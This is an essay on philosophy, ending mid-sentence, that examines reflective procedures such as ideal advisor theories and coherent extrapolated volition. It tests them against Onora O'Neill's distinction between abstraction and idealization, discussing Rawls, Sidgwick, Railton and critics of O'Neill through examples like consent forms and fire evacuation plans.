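# Abstraction and idealization in specifying reflective procedures

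## What a reflective procedure asks us to suppose

People often want things that will do them no good, because they have a fact wrong, reason badly or give way to a passing mood. Several philosophers have proposed that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want under better conditions. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want under such conditions. These proposals all use a reflective procedure. We start from people's actual attitudes, suppose certain changes in those people or their circumstances, and treat the resulting attitudes as a standard. We call each supposed change a stipulation and the resulting preference or choice the verdict.

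A reflective procedure's verdict has more or less authority over the actual person depending on what the procedure stipulates. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, writing about justice and practical reasoning, distinguished abstraction, which omits features of real agents, from idealization, which credits them with capacities they lack. We can use her distinction to sort the stipulations once we have identified them.

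In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this does not help Fred much by handing him box A, and Yudkowsky gave four accounts of why. Fred would be disappointed with A and happier with B. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and picked A only because of his guess. He would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

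All four accounts favor box B, but they are different tests. Appealing to "the box containing the diamond" requires only a correct description of what the actual Fred wants, not a hypothetical Fred. Asking what he would have chosen had he known is a reflective procedure with a single stipulation. This case is easy because the accounts agree, but we should not expect them to keep agreeing as we stipulate more.

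Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition, as opposed to his decision. Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want after specified enhancements, worked out from what they are like now. An enhancement is any supposed improvement in knowledge, ability, character or circumstances. The helper still has to decide what to do with the result. The options Yudkowsky lists include advising Fred, letting him look inside the boxes, giving him box B, and letting him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

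### From Sidgwick to the ideal advisor

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick began from Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. An obvious objection is that people want things they know to be bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick answered that the drinker foresees the after-effects without feeling them in advance, so the forecast has too little effect on his present desire. He therefore required the forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual".

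Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as "what he would now desire and seek on the whole" if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, where every course open to him led. This definition compares all the courses at once, from the person's present standpoint. It corrects a simpler one, on which his good is what he would seek if he foresaw all the consequences of seeking it and imagined them adequately. Sidgwick objected to the simpler definition because some conduct changes a person's desires for the worse, and a man who ends up living as a "contented pig" will never regret the choices that took him there. He thought the corrected definition admissible and noted that it rests on facts alone, actual or hypothetical, with no separate judgment of value. But he preferred to define a person's ultimate good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

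In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls applied Sidgwick's formula to whole plans of life. He held that the plan that determines a person's good is the one he would choose, from those the principles of rational choice allow, with "full awareness of the relevant facts" and after careful thought about the consequences. Rawls supposed that the chooser makes no errors of reasoning, has no misconceptions about what he really wants, knows completely what each plan would lead to, can rank any two plans consistently, and can hold to his chosen plan against temptation. He did not expect anyone to meet these conditions. He called the plan of a real person who does his best with the information he has "subjectively rational", even if it turns out badly.

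In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt replaced the perfect chooser with something closer to a treatment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt called it "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant confronting a desire with relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. He barred the influence of prestige, evaluative language, reward, punishment and artificially induced moods, so that only facts and logic could affect the outcome. He accepted the odd consequence that a desire is rational if it was learned so firmly in childhood that no information will shift it.

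Simply asking what the enhanced person wants creates a difficulty. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times, so has no desire to look them up.

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoided the trouble by making the enhanced person an advisor. He imagines giving an actual individual, A, "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about his constitution, circumstances and history, and calls the enhanced individual A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's actual condition. In Railton's example, Lonnie is a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated,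 that milk would make him worse and that clear liquids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Philosophers call such a figure an ideal advisor. They still dispute the account; Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argued that it can hardly achieve all its goals.

We can read the advisor's verdict as making something valuable (the constitutive reading) or as evidence about what is valuable or wanted (the evidential reading). Muehlhauser and crazy88 hold that ideal advisor theories typically define value and so need a plausible answer in every case, whereas a procedure for guiding an AI can work if it is reasonably accurate. Railton's view fits the constitutive reading badly, because he held that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings both make clear liquids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend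 them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted to solve a practical problem, which was how to give a superintelligent AI a goal that would not depend on its programmers getting every moral question right at the first attempt. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI would act on the points where humanity's extrapolated volitions agree. He intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first instruction whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Humanity's extrapolated wish might be to replace the procedure with something else.

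*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, is a later statement of the proposal, and Yudkowsky was still adding notes to it in 2023. It recommends CEV only for an AI that its builders can already align on very complicated goals, and advises against it for the first advanced AI. Its summary is shorter than the 2004 one and differs from it in every clause.

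| Clause in 2004 | Yudkowsky's explanation | Arbital's summary |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred learns which box holds the diamond. | "We knew everything the AI knew" |
| "thought faster" | After another week's thought, you find a simpler way to reach a banana. | We could "think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments" |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would repudiate the plan. | We "knew ourselves perfectly" and had better self-control or ability to modify ourselves |
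| "had grown up farther together" | The extrapolation includes people's influence on one another. | No counterpart |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI leaves options open. | The AI acts only so far as most people would predictably want the same things |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Strength counts as well as numbers: a firm 10% may offset a lukewarm, muddled 60%. | As above |
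| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Only those desires count that the person would want to count. | No counterpart |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure may rewrite or replace itself. | No counterpart |

The clauses on knowledge, thought, character and growing up together are stipulations about people. The clauses on convergence and coherence specify which verdicts the AI may act on, and the last two clauses make the procedure itself subject to people's wishes.

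Arbital's wording is much stronger than the 2004 wording. A single fact can satisfy "knew more". Fred learns where the diamond is and otherwise remains the man who asked for box A. No human has ever known everything a superintelligence would know, and a Fred who did would have few of his old beliefs left. Similarly, spending an extra week on the banana problem is far from considering all the arguments at a machine's speed. The character clauses differ in kind. The 2004 standard came from each person's own aspirations, so someone who hoped to become gentler and someone who hoped to become tougher might change in different directions, whereas perfect self-knowledge is the same requirement for everyone.

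The strength of the idealization varies within Arbital. A passage on individuals mentions only increases in knowledge, consideration of arguments and reflectivity. The illustration assumes even less. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring that because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know about the refrigerator.

The older literature has the same gap between example and definition. Lonnie-Plus knows everything about Lonnie, yet his advice depends on one medical fact that any pharmacist could supply. Railton suggested that we might close this gap in steps. We seem to have fairly definite views about how a person's desires would change after a limited change in belief, and a series of limited changes can add up to a large one, so perhaps we can extend those views to A+. He conceded that this works only if the order of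 the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he called a big "if".

The maximal wording, "everything the AI knew", still has an advantage over "knew more", which leaves open how much more Fred knows and which facts. If Fred learns where the diamond is, he wants box B, but if he also learns that the diamond is stolen, he may want neither box. "Knew more" therefore gives no settled verdict until someone chooses a stopping point. The maximal wording sets one, but a Fred who knew everything the AI knew would be very unlike the Fred who asked.

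Recent work on AI alignment has mostly moved away from CEV while keeping parts of it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues for a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness in AI systems, observes that CEV's phrase "knew more, thought faster" presupposes accuracy and competence. We can check accuracy and competence against the world today, but not CEV's verdict.

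### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky offered three measures of how an extrapolation turns out. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Box B is at a short distance, because Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside. At a long distance, the present person finds the verdict incomprehensible.

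Spread is how unpredictable the verdict is. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can now calculate, your volition about the banana has some spread.

A person's volition is muddled when it contradicts itself, as when he would not want a banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it.

Yudkowsky also imagined that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asked what Fred's volition would be about how to write the code of a safe AI. The distance is enormous, because Fred would need years of education, new skills and perhaps greater intelligence. There is spread too, because the different people Fred might become would probably write different AIs. But enhancing a person can also reduce spread. Someone who cannot decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia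 if he were nicer.

Distance depends partly on what people are used to. Yudkowsky placed Fred's change of heart about killing Steve at a medium distance, but suspected that people who routinely modified their own minds would call it short. He also proposed that more distant verdicts should have less influence, especially when they recommend a positive step.

### Changing the agent and changing the circumstances

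A stipulation can change the agent, the agent's circumstances or both, and the usual phrases don't make clear which. Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" by giving the person an extra week, which changes only the time available. He then says the phrase also covers thinking smarter, with more neurons or more computing power, which changes the mind itself.

"Knew more" can similarly be read in two ways. One can let Fred look in the boxes, or one can use the method Yudkowsky described in a comment on the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88, which is to build a model of how the person decides, separate his values from his beliefs, replace those beliefs with the AI's picture of the world, and run the model again. For one fact about a box, the two methods give the same result. They may give different results for the hunter-gatherer, because years of study would probably change his values along with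 his beliefs, while the substitution is meant to keep his values fixed.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" is largely about circumstances. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate who you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell.

Circumstances also enter as the situation for which the enhanced agent chooses. Railton changed the agent and kept this situation fixed. Lonnie-Plus is fully informed, but he chooses for a Lonnie who is still ill, homesick and averse to clear liquids. Rawls also fitted plans to a person's real endowments and surroundings, but he supposed that the chooser can resist temptation. If we apply that supposition literally to a man who cannot resist alcohol, the best plan for him might include keeping wine in the house for guests. This verdict is a very short distance from his present outlook, since he would understand it at once and probably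 like it, but it could ruin him. Railton's advisor would choose for the man as he is and tell him to pour the wine away.

A plan that would work for this man whether or not he can resist simply leaves out his self-control, while one that works only if he can resist depends on something false about him. CEV supposes that people know more, think faster, have become who they wished to be and have grown up farther together. We need to examine each of these suppositions in the same way, to see whether it leaves something out or adds something false.

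## O'Neill's distinction between abstraction and idealization

O'Neill came to the distinction through an old complaint about moral theories. Her lecture *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987) begins with Burke, Bentham, Hegel and Marx, who seldom agreed but all found certain ethical theories, especially theories of rights, too abstract. Later critics have said the same of consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results. O'Neill thought that many of these critics had found a real fault but were wrong to call it abstraction. In her view, the theories did omit a great deal, but they went wrong by describing people falsely.

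O'Neill worked out this distinction in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), a paper about poor women in poor economies. These women both depend on and support others. They raise children, grow crops and do insecure, badly paid work, with little control over their circumstances. Some theorists wanted principles of justice that take no account of sex or nationality, but O'Neill observed that such principles often suit people who already have power and money. Their opponents wanted principles rooted in the traditions of actual communities, but many of those traditions subordinate women. O'Neill argued that we don't have to choose between these approaches, because we can keep principles general by leaving out differences between people, as long as we do not also describe people as more rational or more independent than they are.

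### Whether the conclusion needs a false predicate

For O'Neill, abstraction is "a matter of detaching certain claims from others". Abstract reasoning leaves out some predicates, which are things we can truly or falsely say of someone, such as "has children" or "never miscalculates", and it does not depend on whether people satisfy them. For example, the rule that every passenger needs a ticket leaves out the passenger's age, height and reason for traveling, and holds whatever these are. O'Neill remarked that we admire mathematicians and physicists for abstracting, and pay accountants and lawyers well for it. Nobody can avoid abstracting, because even the most detailed description leaves something open.

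Reasoning idealizes when its claims depend on people satisfying a predicate they do not in fact satisfy. We can combine the two definitions into a test, which takes a predicate P and an argument that someone applies to a group of agents.

- The argument abstracts from P if its conclusion stands whether or not P holds of the agents.
- The argument idealizes if its conclusion needs P, and P is false of some or all of the agents.

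If the conclusion needs P and P is true of all the agents, P is just a true premise and the argument does neither.

Whether an argument idealizes depends on whom it is about. If a pension scheme works only when its members understand compound interest, the argument for it assumes that they do. That assumption may be true of actuaries, but it becomes an idealization if the government extends the scheme to everyone, because many people don't understand compound interest.

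P can also be negative. An argument that works only for people with no dependents idealizes when we apply it to parents, even though it seems to take something away from them rather than add anything. An argument that abstracts from dependents must reach a conclusion that holds whether or not people have them. O'Neill covered this case by writing that abstract reasoning does not rely on the "satisfaction or non-satisfaction" of what it omits. She later called this bracketing. Hope (2016) defends her in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason* against a critic who takes bracketing a feature to mean denying it.

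We have to apply the test to what an argument relies on, which may differ from what its author mentions. An author may speak of perfect reasoners but reach a conclusion that holds equally for poor ones, in which case we can drop the assumption of perfection without affecting the argument. Another may never mention independence but reach a conclusion that fails for anyone who lacks it. O'Neill was mostly concerned with arguments of the second kind, which she called "idealization masquerading as abstraction".

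### False of everyone, or true of a few

In a critical account of O'Neill's view, Favara's *Abstraction and Idealization* describes two ways to end up with a false predicate. We can invent one that no human being satisfies, for example by supposing that everybody is perfectly rational. Or we can take something true of some people and extend it to everyone, for example by supposing that everybody has an IQ of 200.

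O'Neill classed standard accounts of rational choice as idealizations. She wrote that they require more information, coherence and calculating power than any human agent has, though people may come close in "restricted shopping and gambling contexts".

Independence is more complicated because the word covers two predicates. Nobody is fully independent of other people, so a theory that assumes full independence is false of everyone. But some people have what O'Neill called "ordinary independence", meaning they have enough of their own to support themselves and anyone who relies on them, so they can turn down a bad offer without going hungry. A theory that assumes only ordinary independence is true of them but false of a woman whose food and housing depend on her husband's relatives.

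The difference affects who bears the consequences of the mistake. If everybody falls equally short of a predicate, the theory may be useless to everybody. If some people satisfy it, the theory works for them, and they may never notice the mistake. In practice there is no sharp line between the two cases, because people fall short of an impossible standard by different amounts. O'Neill thought that the ideals of agency in liberal theories were closer to feasible for men than for women, and that the matching ideal of national sovereignty was closer to feasible for developed societies than for developing ones.

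### Rawls's original position

O'Neill's most detailed example is the original position, the thought experiment at the center of Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social and economic position, natural talents or conception of a good life. Since the choosers know less than real people do, Rawls seems only to have left things out.

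This is right up to a point. We can restate the ignorance in Rawls's argument as a rule about arguments: nobody may support a principle of justice by appealing to his own wealth, talents or values. Ignorance might seem to be a false predicate, since real people know their own class and talents, but the rule assumes nothing false about anyone. If Rawls's reasoning still works when restated this way, the ignorance abstracts rather than idealizes.

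O'Neill's objection concerns the reasoning and desires that Rawls left the choosers with. She traced his steps in "Constructivisms in Ethics" (1989), reprinted in the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015). Rawls treated reason as purely instrumental, meaning that it finds means to ends a person already has. The choosers' ignorance stops them from picking principles that favor themselves. But instrumental reasoners with no idea of what they want cannot choose anything, so Rawls allowed them to know that they want certain "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He gave them no desires that refer to other people's desires, which excluded altruism, malice and envy. This left them with no reason to care what happens after they die, so he made one more exception and had them care about their immediate descendants.

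O'Neill called this "artful tailoring", and argued that an ideal of the person guided what Rawls left out. His choosers want a standard list of goods, each for himself and independently of the others. Real people's desires depend on one another. A mother may want a higher income mainly for her children, and a man may want one mainly to earn more than his brother. O'Neill concluded that the construction relies on a mutual independence that is "false of all human beings", and that it idealizes social relations as much as an assumption of universal altruism would.

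O'Neill argues that Rawls's choosers would have nothing to go on without the list of goods. This shows that Rawls needed some assumption about what they want, but not that he needed to assume their desires were independent, or that choosers with interlocking desires would have picked different principles. She could point to critics who blamed the same ideal for the priority Rawls gave to liberty, but she left the details of that debate aside.

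Rawls later acknowledged the ideal. By 1980 he described the choosers as moved by their interest in exercising certain moral powers, and by 1985 he presented this ideal of the person as one that citizens of modern democracies already shared. O'Neill replied that ideals need defending too, and that a defense based on what "we" believe gives people who believe something else no reason to accept them.

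In a footnote to her paper on gender and borders, O'Neill considered a more drastic reading, that Rawls may have suppressed the differences between the choosers so thoroughly that they are no longer a group. The principles would then come from "a single ideally informed and dispassionate figure", and his theory would idealize from the start. This figure has much in common with an ideal advisor, though O'Neill did not draw the comparison.

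### Families and states

Rawls's exception for descendants led to a second idealization. To give his choosers a reason to care about the future, he suggested that we think of them as heads or representatives of families. O'Neill pointed out that he thereby settled a question of justice without discussing it. Principles chosen by heads of families are fair to everybody only if each head speaks fairly for the other members. Her complaint was that Rawls took for granted a just form of family, in which some people can properly represent the interests of others. She did not accuse him of insisting that the heads be men.

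A principle that forbids fraud abstracts from family life, since it applies to husbands, wives and strangers, whether or not they get on. A principle that is fair to a wife only if her husband looks after her interests idealizes family life, because it assumes that he does. That may be true in some families, but in others the husband controls the money and the wife goes without. O'Neill wrote that making this assumption "buries the question of gender justice rather than resolving it".

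Her example from international politics has the same structure. Writers on global justice often treat the world as a set of separate sovereign states. We abstract when we talk about states without mentioning their size or climate. But O'Neill argued that a world of "mutually impervious" states is an idealized version of ours, or perhaps of what ours once was. Transnational corporations, international agencies and regional associations affect what happens inside borders, and even superpowers have limited power. She noted that the two traditional schools shared the mistake. Realists thought states exempt from moral demands and idealists thought them accountable, but both took states to be the main actors.

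The argument that each government is responsible for relieving poverty at home, so that help from abroad is generous but optional, assumes that governments control the resources and economic forces that make their citizens poor or rich. The government of a country with a tiny tax base, whose farmers depend on prices set in distant markets, lacks that control. O'Neill thought that this picture of states helps explain why people so readily classify development as "aid" and not as a matter of justice. As with personal independence, no state fits the picture fully, but a rich one comes much closer than a poor one.

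### A consent form with twelve risks

A hospital gives every patient a sheet listing twelve risks for each of two operations, with a percentage beside each risk, and counts a signature as informed consent to the operation the patient picks. The procedure secures informed consent only if the patient can compare the figures. A retired statistician might manage that, but a frightened man who has never been comfortable with percentages probably could not, and would sign anyway.

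By contrast, the principle that staff must not deceive patients about the risks protects the statistician and the frightened man equally, and it doesn't depend on how well either handles numbers. It is also much vaguer than the form, because it doesn't specify what a nurse should say. To follow it, she has to find out what this particular man can take in, and perhaps talk him through the two or three risks that matter most to him.

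O'Neill's account of justice has the same two stages. We leave out people's differences to reach the principles, then consider their actual capacities and opportunities when we apply those principles. For the second stage, O'Neill proposed asking whether the people under an arrangement could have refused or renegotiated it. She also argued by comparison with medicine that, since it would be absurd to design consent procedures for an "ideal rational patient", we should find it equally absurd to judge a poor woman's consent by what an ideally rational and independent woman in her place could have refused.

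### What idealization does to real people

O'Neill thought that idealization does two kinds of harm. Idealized reasoning fails to apply to the people it is supposed to be about, and it may make those people look defective.

The failure to apply follows from the definition. If an argument relies on P and P is false of someone, it gives us no reason to accept its conclusion in that person's case. The conclusion could still be true. The frightened patient may have picked the operation that suits him best, but his signature is not evidence that he did.

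In her Aristotelian Society paper, O'Neill answered theorists who defend their ideals as simplifications by arguing that a theory simplifies when it leaves things out or smooths out variations, and that a predicate which is not even approximately true of people does neither. For example, an elevator designer can simplify by counting every passenger as 75 kilograms, because the average is close enough for the elevator to work, but not by counting them all as weightless. Some cases remain unclear, because how close is close enough depends on what we do with the conclusion. An error that would not matter in estimating how many patients will choose surgery could matter a great deal in deciding whether one of them has agreed to it.

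The second harm occurs only when someone mistakes the model for a description. If a theorist presents an improved version of certain people's characteristics as though it were true of everyone, those who don't match it are, O'Neill wrote, "then seen as defective or inadequate". Hospital staff might record the man who asks the surgeon to choose for him as a poor decision-maker, even though the only fault was in the form.

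Most of O'Neill's cases concern consent under pressure. A farmer who will need another loan next season cannot object much to the price her creditor offers for her crop. If we picture both as independent traders, her agreement shows that the deal was fair, and we have no reason to ask what would have happened if she had refused. Similarly, when women go along with arrangements that subordinate them, observers who assume that anyone could have objected may wonder whether to blame the women for servility. O'Neill concluded that justice demands more of us when we deal with weaker people, because they are easier to deceive and coerce, and that idealized theories tend to obscure this.

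O'Neill argued for this second harm from examples and did not try to measure how often it occurs. It is easier to avoid than the first. A theorist who openly says that nobody meets the standard need not think less of people who fail to meet it, though the reasoning still won't apply to them. But the second harm is probably the main reason the distinction is still used. Marey (2021), in *On Onora O'Neill's Critique of Rawls, and on Rawls' non-Kantianism*, values the distinction as a way to identify political principles whose grounds exclude some people, and the philosopher Charles Mills applied it to race.

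### Where O'Neill accepted idealization

O'Neill objected to idealization in practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, but she did not want to ban it everywhere. In her 1996 book *Towards Justice and Virtue*, she allowed that scientific explanations may need to assume frictionless motion or a perfect vacuum, as Favara reports, and that economists have learned something about human behavior from models of rational choice.

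A physicist who calculates how fast a block slides down a frictionless slope can time a real block and attribute the discrepancy to friction, not to a fault in the block. But when a theory is supposed to guide action, a mismatch between the theory and people need not count against the theory, because we can always tell people to do better. Sometimes that is the right response, as when a theory forbids cruelty and people are cruel, but it is a bad one when the theory requires something they cannot do.

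The same model can therefore be acceptable in one use and harmful in another. To predict how money will move when fees change, an economist may assume that savers compare every available fund correctly, and can drop the assumption if the prediction fails. But if a minister uses the same assumption to justify leaving savers to choose without help, those who choose badly will bear the cost. A reflective procedure is likewise open to O'Neill's objection whenever someone uses its verdict to decide what to do for a person.

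In *Practical reason*, a chapter of the same book, O'Neill (1996) suggested that practical reasoning could avoid idealization by discarding the implausible starting points and keeping a minimal set of convincing ones. She noted that there are many well-established truths about human life to draw on. She had already tried something similar in her Aristotelian Society paper, where she assumed only that there are many agents, who may affect one another, can follow some form of social life, look for some means to their ends, and depend on one another to varying degrees.

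She admitted that we cannot work out from so little which principles these agents would choose, so she asked instead which principles all of them could live by. Deception fails because if everybody made it a principle, there would be no trust left for a deceiver to exploit. Coercion fails too, because victims cannot act on their coercer's principle while they are being coerced. These results hold for clever and slow agents alike, but they leave most practical questions open.

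A reflective procedure cannot retreat in the same way, because it is meant to determine what a person would want, and that requires enough material to settle a definite preference. Some of that material comes from the person's actual attitudes. The rest comes from the stipulations, which may not be true of him.

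## Objections to the distinction

Some of O'Neill's critics deny that leaving a feature out differs from assuming something false. Others accept the difference but think that false assumptions are often useful, or that we should judge a description by how well it suits its purpose as well as by its truth. We can test all these objections on one example. Suppose a housing association has to plan for a fire in a ten-story building with sixty residents, two of whom live on the eighth floor and cannot use stairs.

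### Whether leaving something out denies it

Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Debate*, defended "ideal theory", the kind of political philosophy that describes a perfectly just society or works out principles for people and conditions better than ours. She thought the distinction between abstraction and idealization "flimsy at best", because we can redescribe bracketing a predicate as asserting its absence. On this view, a theorist who leaves out whether people have dependents has in effect claimed that they have none. That claim is false of parents, so the abstraction O'Neill recommended becomes the idealization she condemned.

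Hope sets this objection aside because it contradicts O'Neill's own remarks on bracketing. He is right about what she meant to do, but a critic could reply that it cannot be done, and Favara explains why it can. Suppose that every human being has the properties x, y and z. If we drop z and say only that every human being is x and y, our statement follows from the original description, so it is true if the original is. It also fits more things, such as a creature that is x, y and w. To deny z, we would have to say that human beings are x, y and not z, which contradicts the original. In Favara's terms, the objection rests on confusing generalization, which gives some of the properties people have, with identification, which gives the properties that define them. A theorist denies z only by offering "x and y" as the complete description.

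Two plans for the building both leave out whether every resident can use stairs. In the first, a warden on each floor checks all the apartments and tells the fire crew who is still inside. In the second, people leave by the stairs when the alarm sounds, and the crew does not search because the building is expected to be empty. On Lawford-Smith's redescription, both plans include the claim that everyone can use stairs. But if we add back the two residents on the eighth floor who cannot, the first plan still works, because their warden finds them and the crew goes up for them. The second plan leaves them in a burning building, because it relies on everyone being able to use stairs, while the first does not.

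Lawford-Smith's redescription does hold for prediction, an important kind of reasoning, because a prediction must take into account every cause that makes a difference. A physicist who leaves friction out of the equation for a sliding block gets the same equation as if she had set friction to zero. A reflective procedure makes a similar prediction about a person. If we leave Fred's hatred of Steve out of our model of what Fred would do about Steve, we get the choice of a man who does not hate Steve. We have abstracted from the hatred only if Fred would make the same choice with it. A reflective procedure therefore has much less room to abstract from people's motives than a principle of justice has.

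Hope has met a different misunderstanding at several conferences, and he blames Shue's *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), a well-known paper about the ticking-bomb argument for torture. As Hope reads him, Shue took idealization to add something positive to an example and abstraction to delete something negative. Hope thinks that this misreads O'Neill and makes no sense anyway. Imagining a world without slavery could be described as adding freedom or as removing domination. Similarly, ridding Fred of hatred and giving him good will may be the same change. O'Neill's test avoids this problem. Fred does hate Steve, so a verdict that depends on his not hating Steve relies on something false, however we describe the change.

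### When a false assumption is useful

Stemplowska observed in *What's Ideal about Ideal Theory?* (2008) that philosophers who construct ideal theories know much of what they say will not apply immediately to urgent policy problems. According to Favara, Stemplowska found two uses for the false assumptions in these theories. They can show how far a real constraint shapes our idea of justice. For example, we might think that justice required something different if human nature were more malleable. They can also clarify how two principles are related. If liberty and equality would still conflict in a society with unlimited money, then scarcity does not explain the conflict. Stemplowska and Alan Hamlin made a similar case for false assumptions in 2012. The dissertation *Ideals From A Distance* also defends idealization in moral philosophy, including in theories on which something is good because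 fully informed versions of us would endorse it.

An engineer working on the fire plan might assume that all sixty residents start down the stairs as soon as the alarm sounds. She knows this is false, because people look for their shoes or go back for pets, and two of them cannot use the stairs. If she calculates that the building would empty in four minutes on this assumption, but a drill takes nine, she has reason to look at what the residents do before she spends money on wider stairs.

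We can use a stipulation about Fred in the same way. If he would drop his plan to kill Steve once his hatred was gone, the plan probably comes from hatred and not from, say, a belief that Steve is about to attack him. From this we learn what is driving the actual Fred. O'Neill would have little reason to object, because nobody has yet used the result to decide what to do about him.

Hope doubts that reflection on justice can make much use of false assumptions. He argues that we cannot decide which idealizations are justified until we know what form our reflection should take. He relies on the old distinction between practical reason and theoretical reason, which concerns how things are. He considers reflection on standards of justice and morality practical, and thinks practical reason cannot support many of the idealizations philosophers typically use. An answer to a practical question must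 guide someone's action, and Hope holds that a person who properly knows what to do also knows why. In a 2016 talk he argued that we must therefore start from the concepts agents actually have. As Fletcher reported in *Political Theory Research Group seminar series* (2016), Hope thinks that these concepts depend on people's history and culture, and that we cannot idealize them away. He also sees no point in saying that matters would be different for God or an ideal observer, because neither is an alternative for us.

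Lawford-Smith had already rejected the view that a theory of justice must guide action. She thought part of the purpose of such a theory is to explain what justice is, much as other philosophers use far-fetched cases to find out what knowledge is. Without that understanding, we would not recognize a just society if we had one. She also thought some claims about how things ought to be require nothing of anyone. When someone we love dies in a natural disaster, we feel that life ought not to be so unfair, though nobody could have prevented the death. Hope replies that this is wishful thinking, which is entirely appropriate in grief, but that what ought to happen is a matter for the will.

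The disagreement depends partly on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for us to discover. If we discover them much as scientists discover facts about gases, false assumptions might help us as they help scientists. A reviewer and another philosopher suggested to Hope that his argument presupposes that some forms of moral realism are false. He answered that he was trying to open up a way of rejecting those forms, and admitted that this would need much more work.

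When we use a reflective procedure, we ask both factual and practical questions. What Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was is a factual question, and supposing something false does no harm in answering it. What the helper should do for Fred is a practical question. Even if Hope is right, his argument gives us no reason to stop asking what Fred would choose. It applies when the helper treats the answer as settling what to do. On the constitutive reading, the two questions are harder to separate, because the verdict itself makes box B good for Fred.

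### Truth and fitness for a purpose

Favara accepts that abstraction and idealization differ logically, but thinks the difference gives little help in building a theory. She borrows the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between a description of a thing and a good description to give. A complete description of human beings would include their average height, which has no place in a theory of justice. A theorist can choose from indefinitely many sets of true statements, so the advice to avoid false statements hardly narrows the choice.

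She also thinks the advice is unnecessary, because anyone who asks whether a description suits its purpose will have to ask whether a falsehood in it would defeat that purpose. The advice can also mislead us. Favara holds that O'Neill's complaint that idealized reasoning fails to apply to real people counts only against theories meant to guide action directly. To exclude idealization from practical reasoning altogether, we would have to show that such reasoning has no other purpose that false assumptions could serve.

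Favara therefore classifies descriptions by whether they are true and by whether they suit the theory's purpose. If a description does not suit the purpose, we should revise or reject the theory. The plan for the fire contains examples of all four combinations.

| | Suits the purpose | Does not suit the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| True (abstraction) | To choose the width of the stairs, the planner counts the residents and omits their names. | To decide whether the crew must search, she omits the two residents who cannot use stairs. |
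| False (idealization) | To find out how much delay the stairs cause, she assumes that everyone leaves at once. | To decide how long the fire doors must hold, she assumes that everyone leaves at once. |

Favara underrates O'Neill's test in one respect. Favara would treat the description that omits the two residents as true but unsuited to its purpose. O'Neill would treat the omission as an idealization in disguise, because the decision not to search depends on everyone being able to walk out. Since her test is about what a conclusion relies on, it can identify some of the bad omissions that Favara thinks it misses. It cannot identify all of them. If the planner leaves out how many people live in the building, she has assumed nothing false, but she cannot work out how wide the stairs should be.

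Favara reports that Martha Nussbaum, in a 1993 reply to O'Neill's paper on gender and borders, agreed about discarding idealizations but thought O'Neill's minimal assumptions about agents left out too much. Nussbaum argued that with only these assumptions, we can neither understand ethical life properly nor deal with real conflicts of values. She wanted to start from an account of human functioning, particularly the aspects of living that people consider so important that they could not call a life without them fully human.

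Unlike O'Neill's, this richer starting point risks idealizing, because anything we add might be false of someone the theory covers. If we add a need for close companionship, for instance, we misdescribe a contented hermit. But Nussbaum's complaint also applies to some extent to reflective procedures, because a helper who knows only that Fred has desires and some ability to satisfy them can't tell which box to give him.

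Somebody also has to decide whether a description suits its purpose. Charles Mills recommended "non-idealizing abstractions" for thinking about injustice, but Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, objected that the notion doesn't adequately account for how power influences judgments about whose experiences and interests are relevant. A planning committee with no members from the eighth floor could agree that its description of the building was true and suited the purpose without considering who can use the stairs.

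### Relaxing a false assumption

Defenders of ideal theory often point out that physicists use false assumptions all the time. One example, from Ismael (2016), in *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization in Political Theory*, is the ideal pendulum in Newton's *Principia*. It is a weight on a massless cord, with no air resistance and no friction at the pivot. Its period, the time it takes to swing out and back, is

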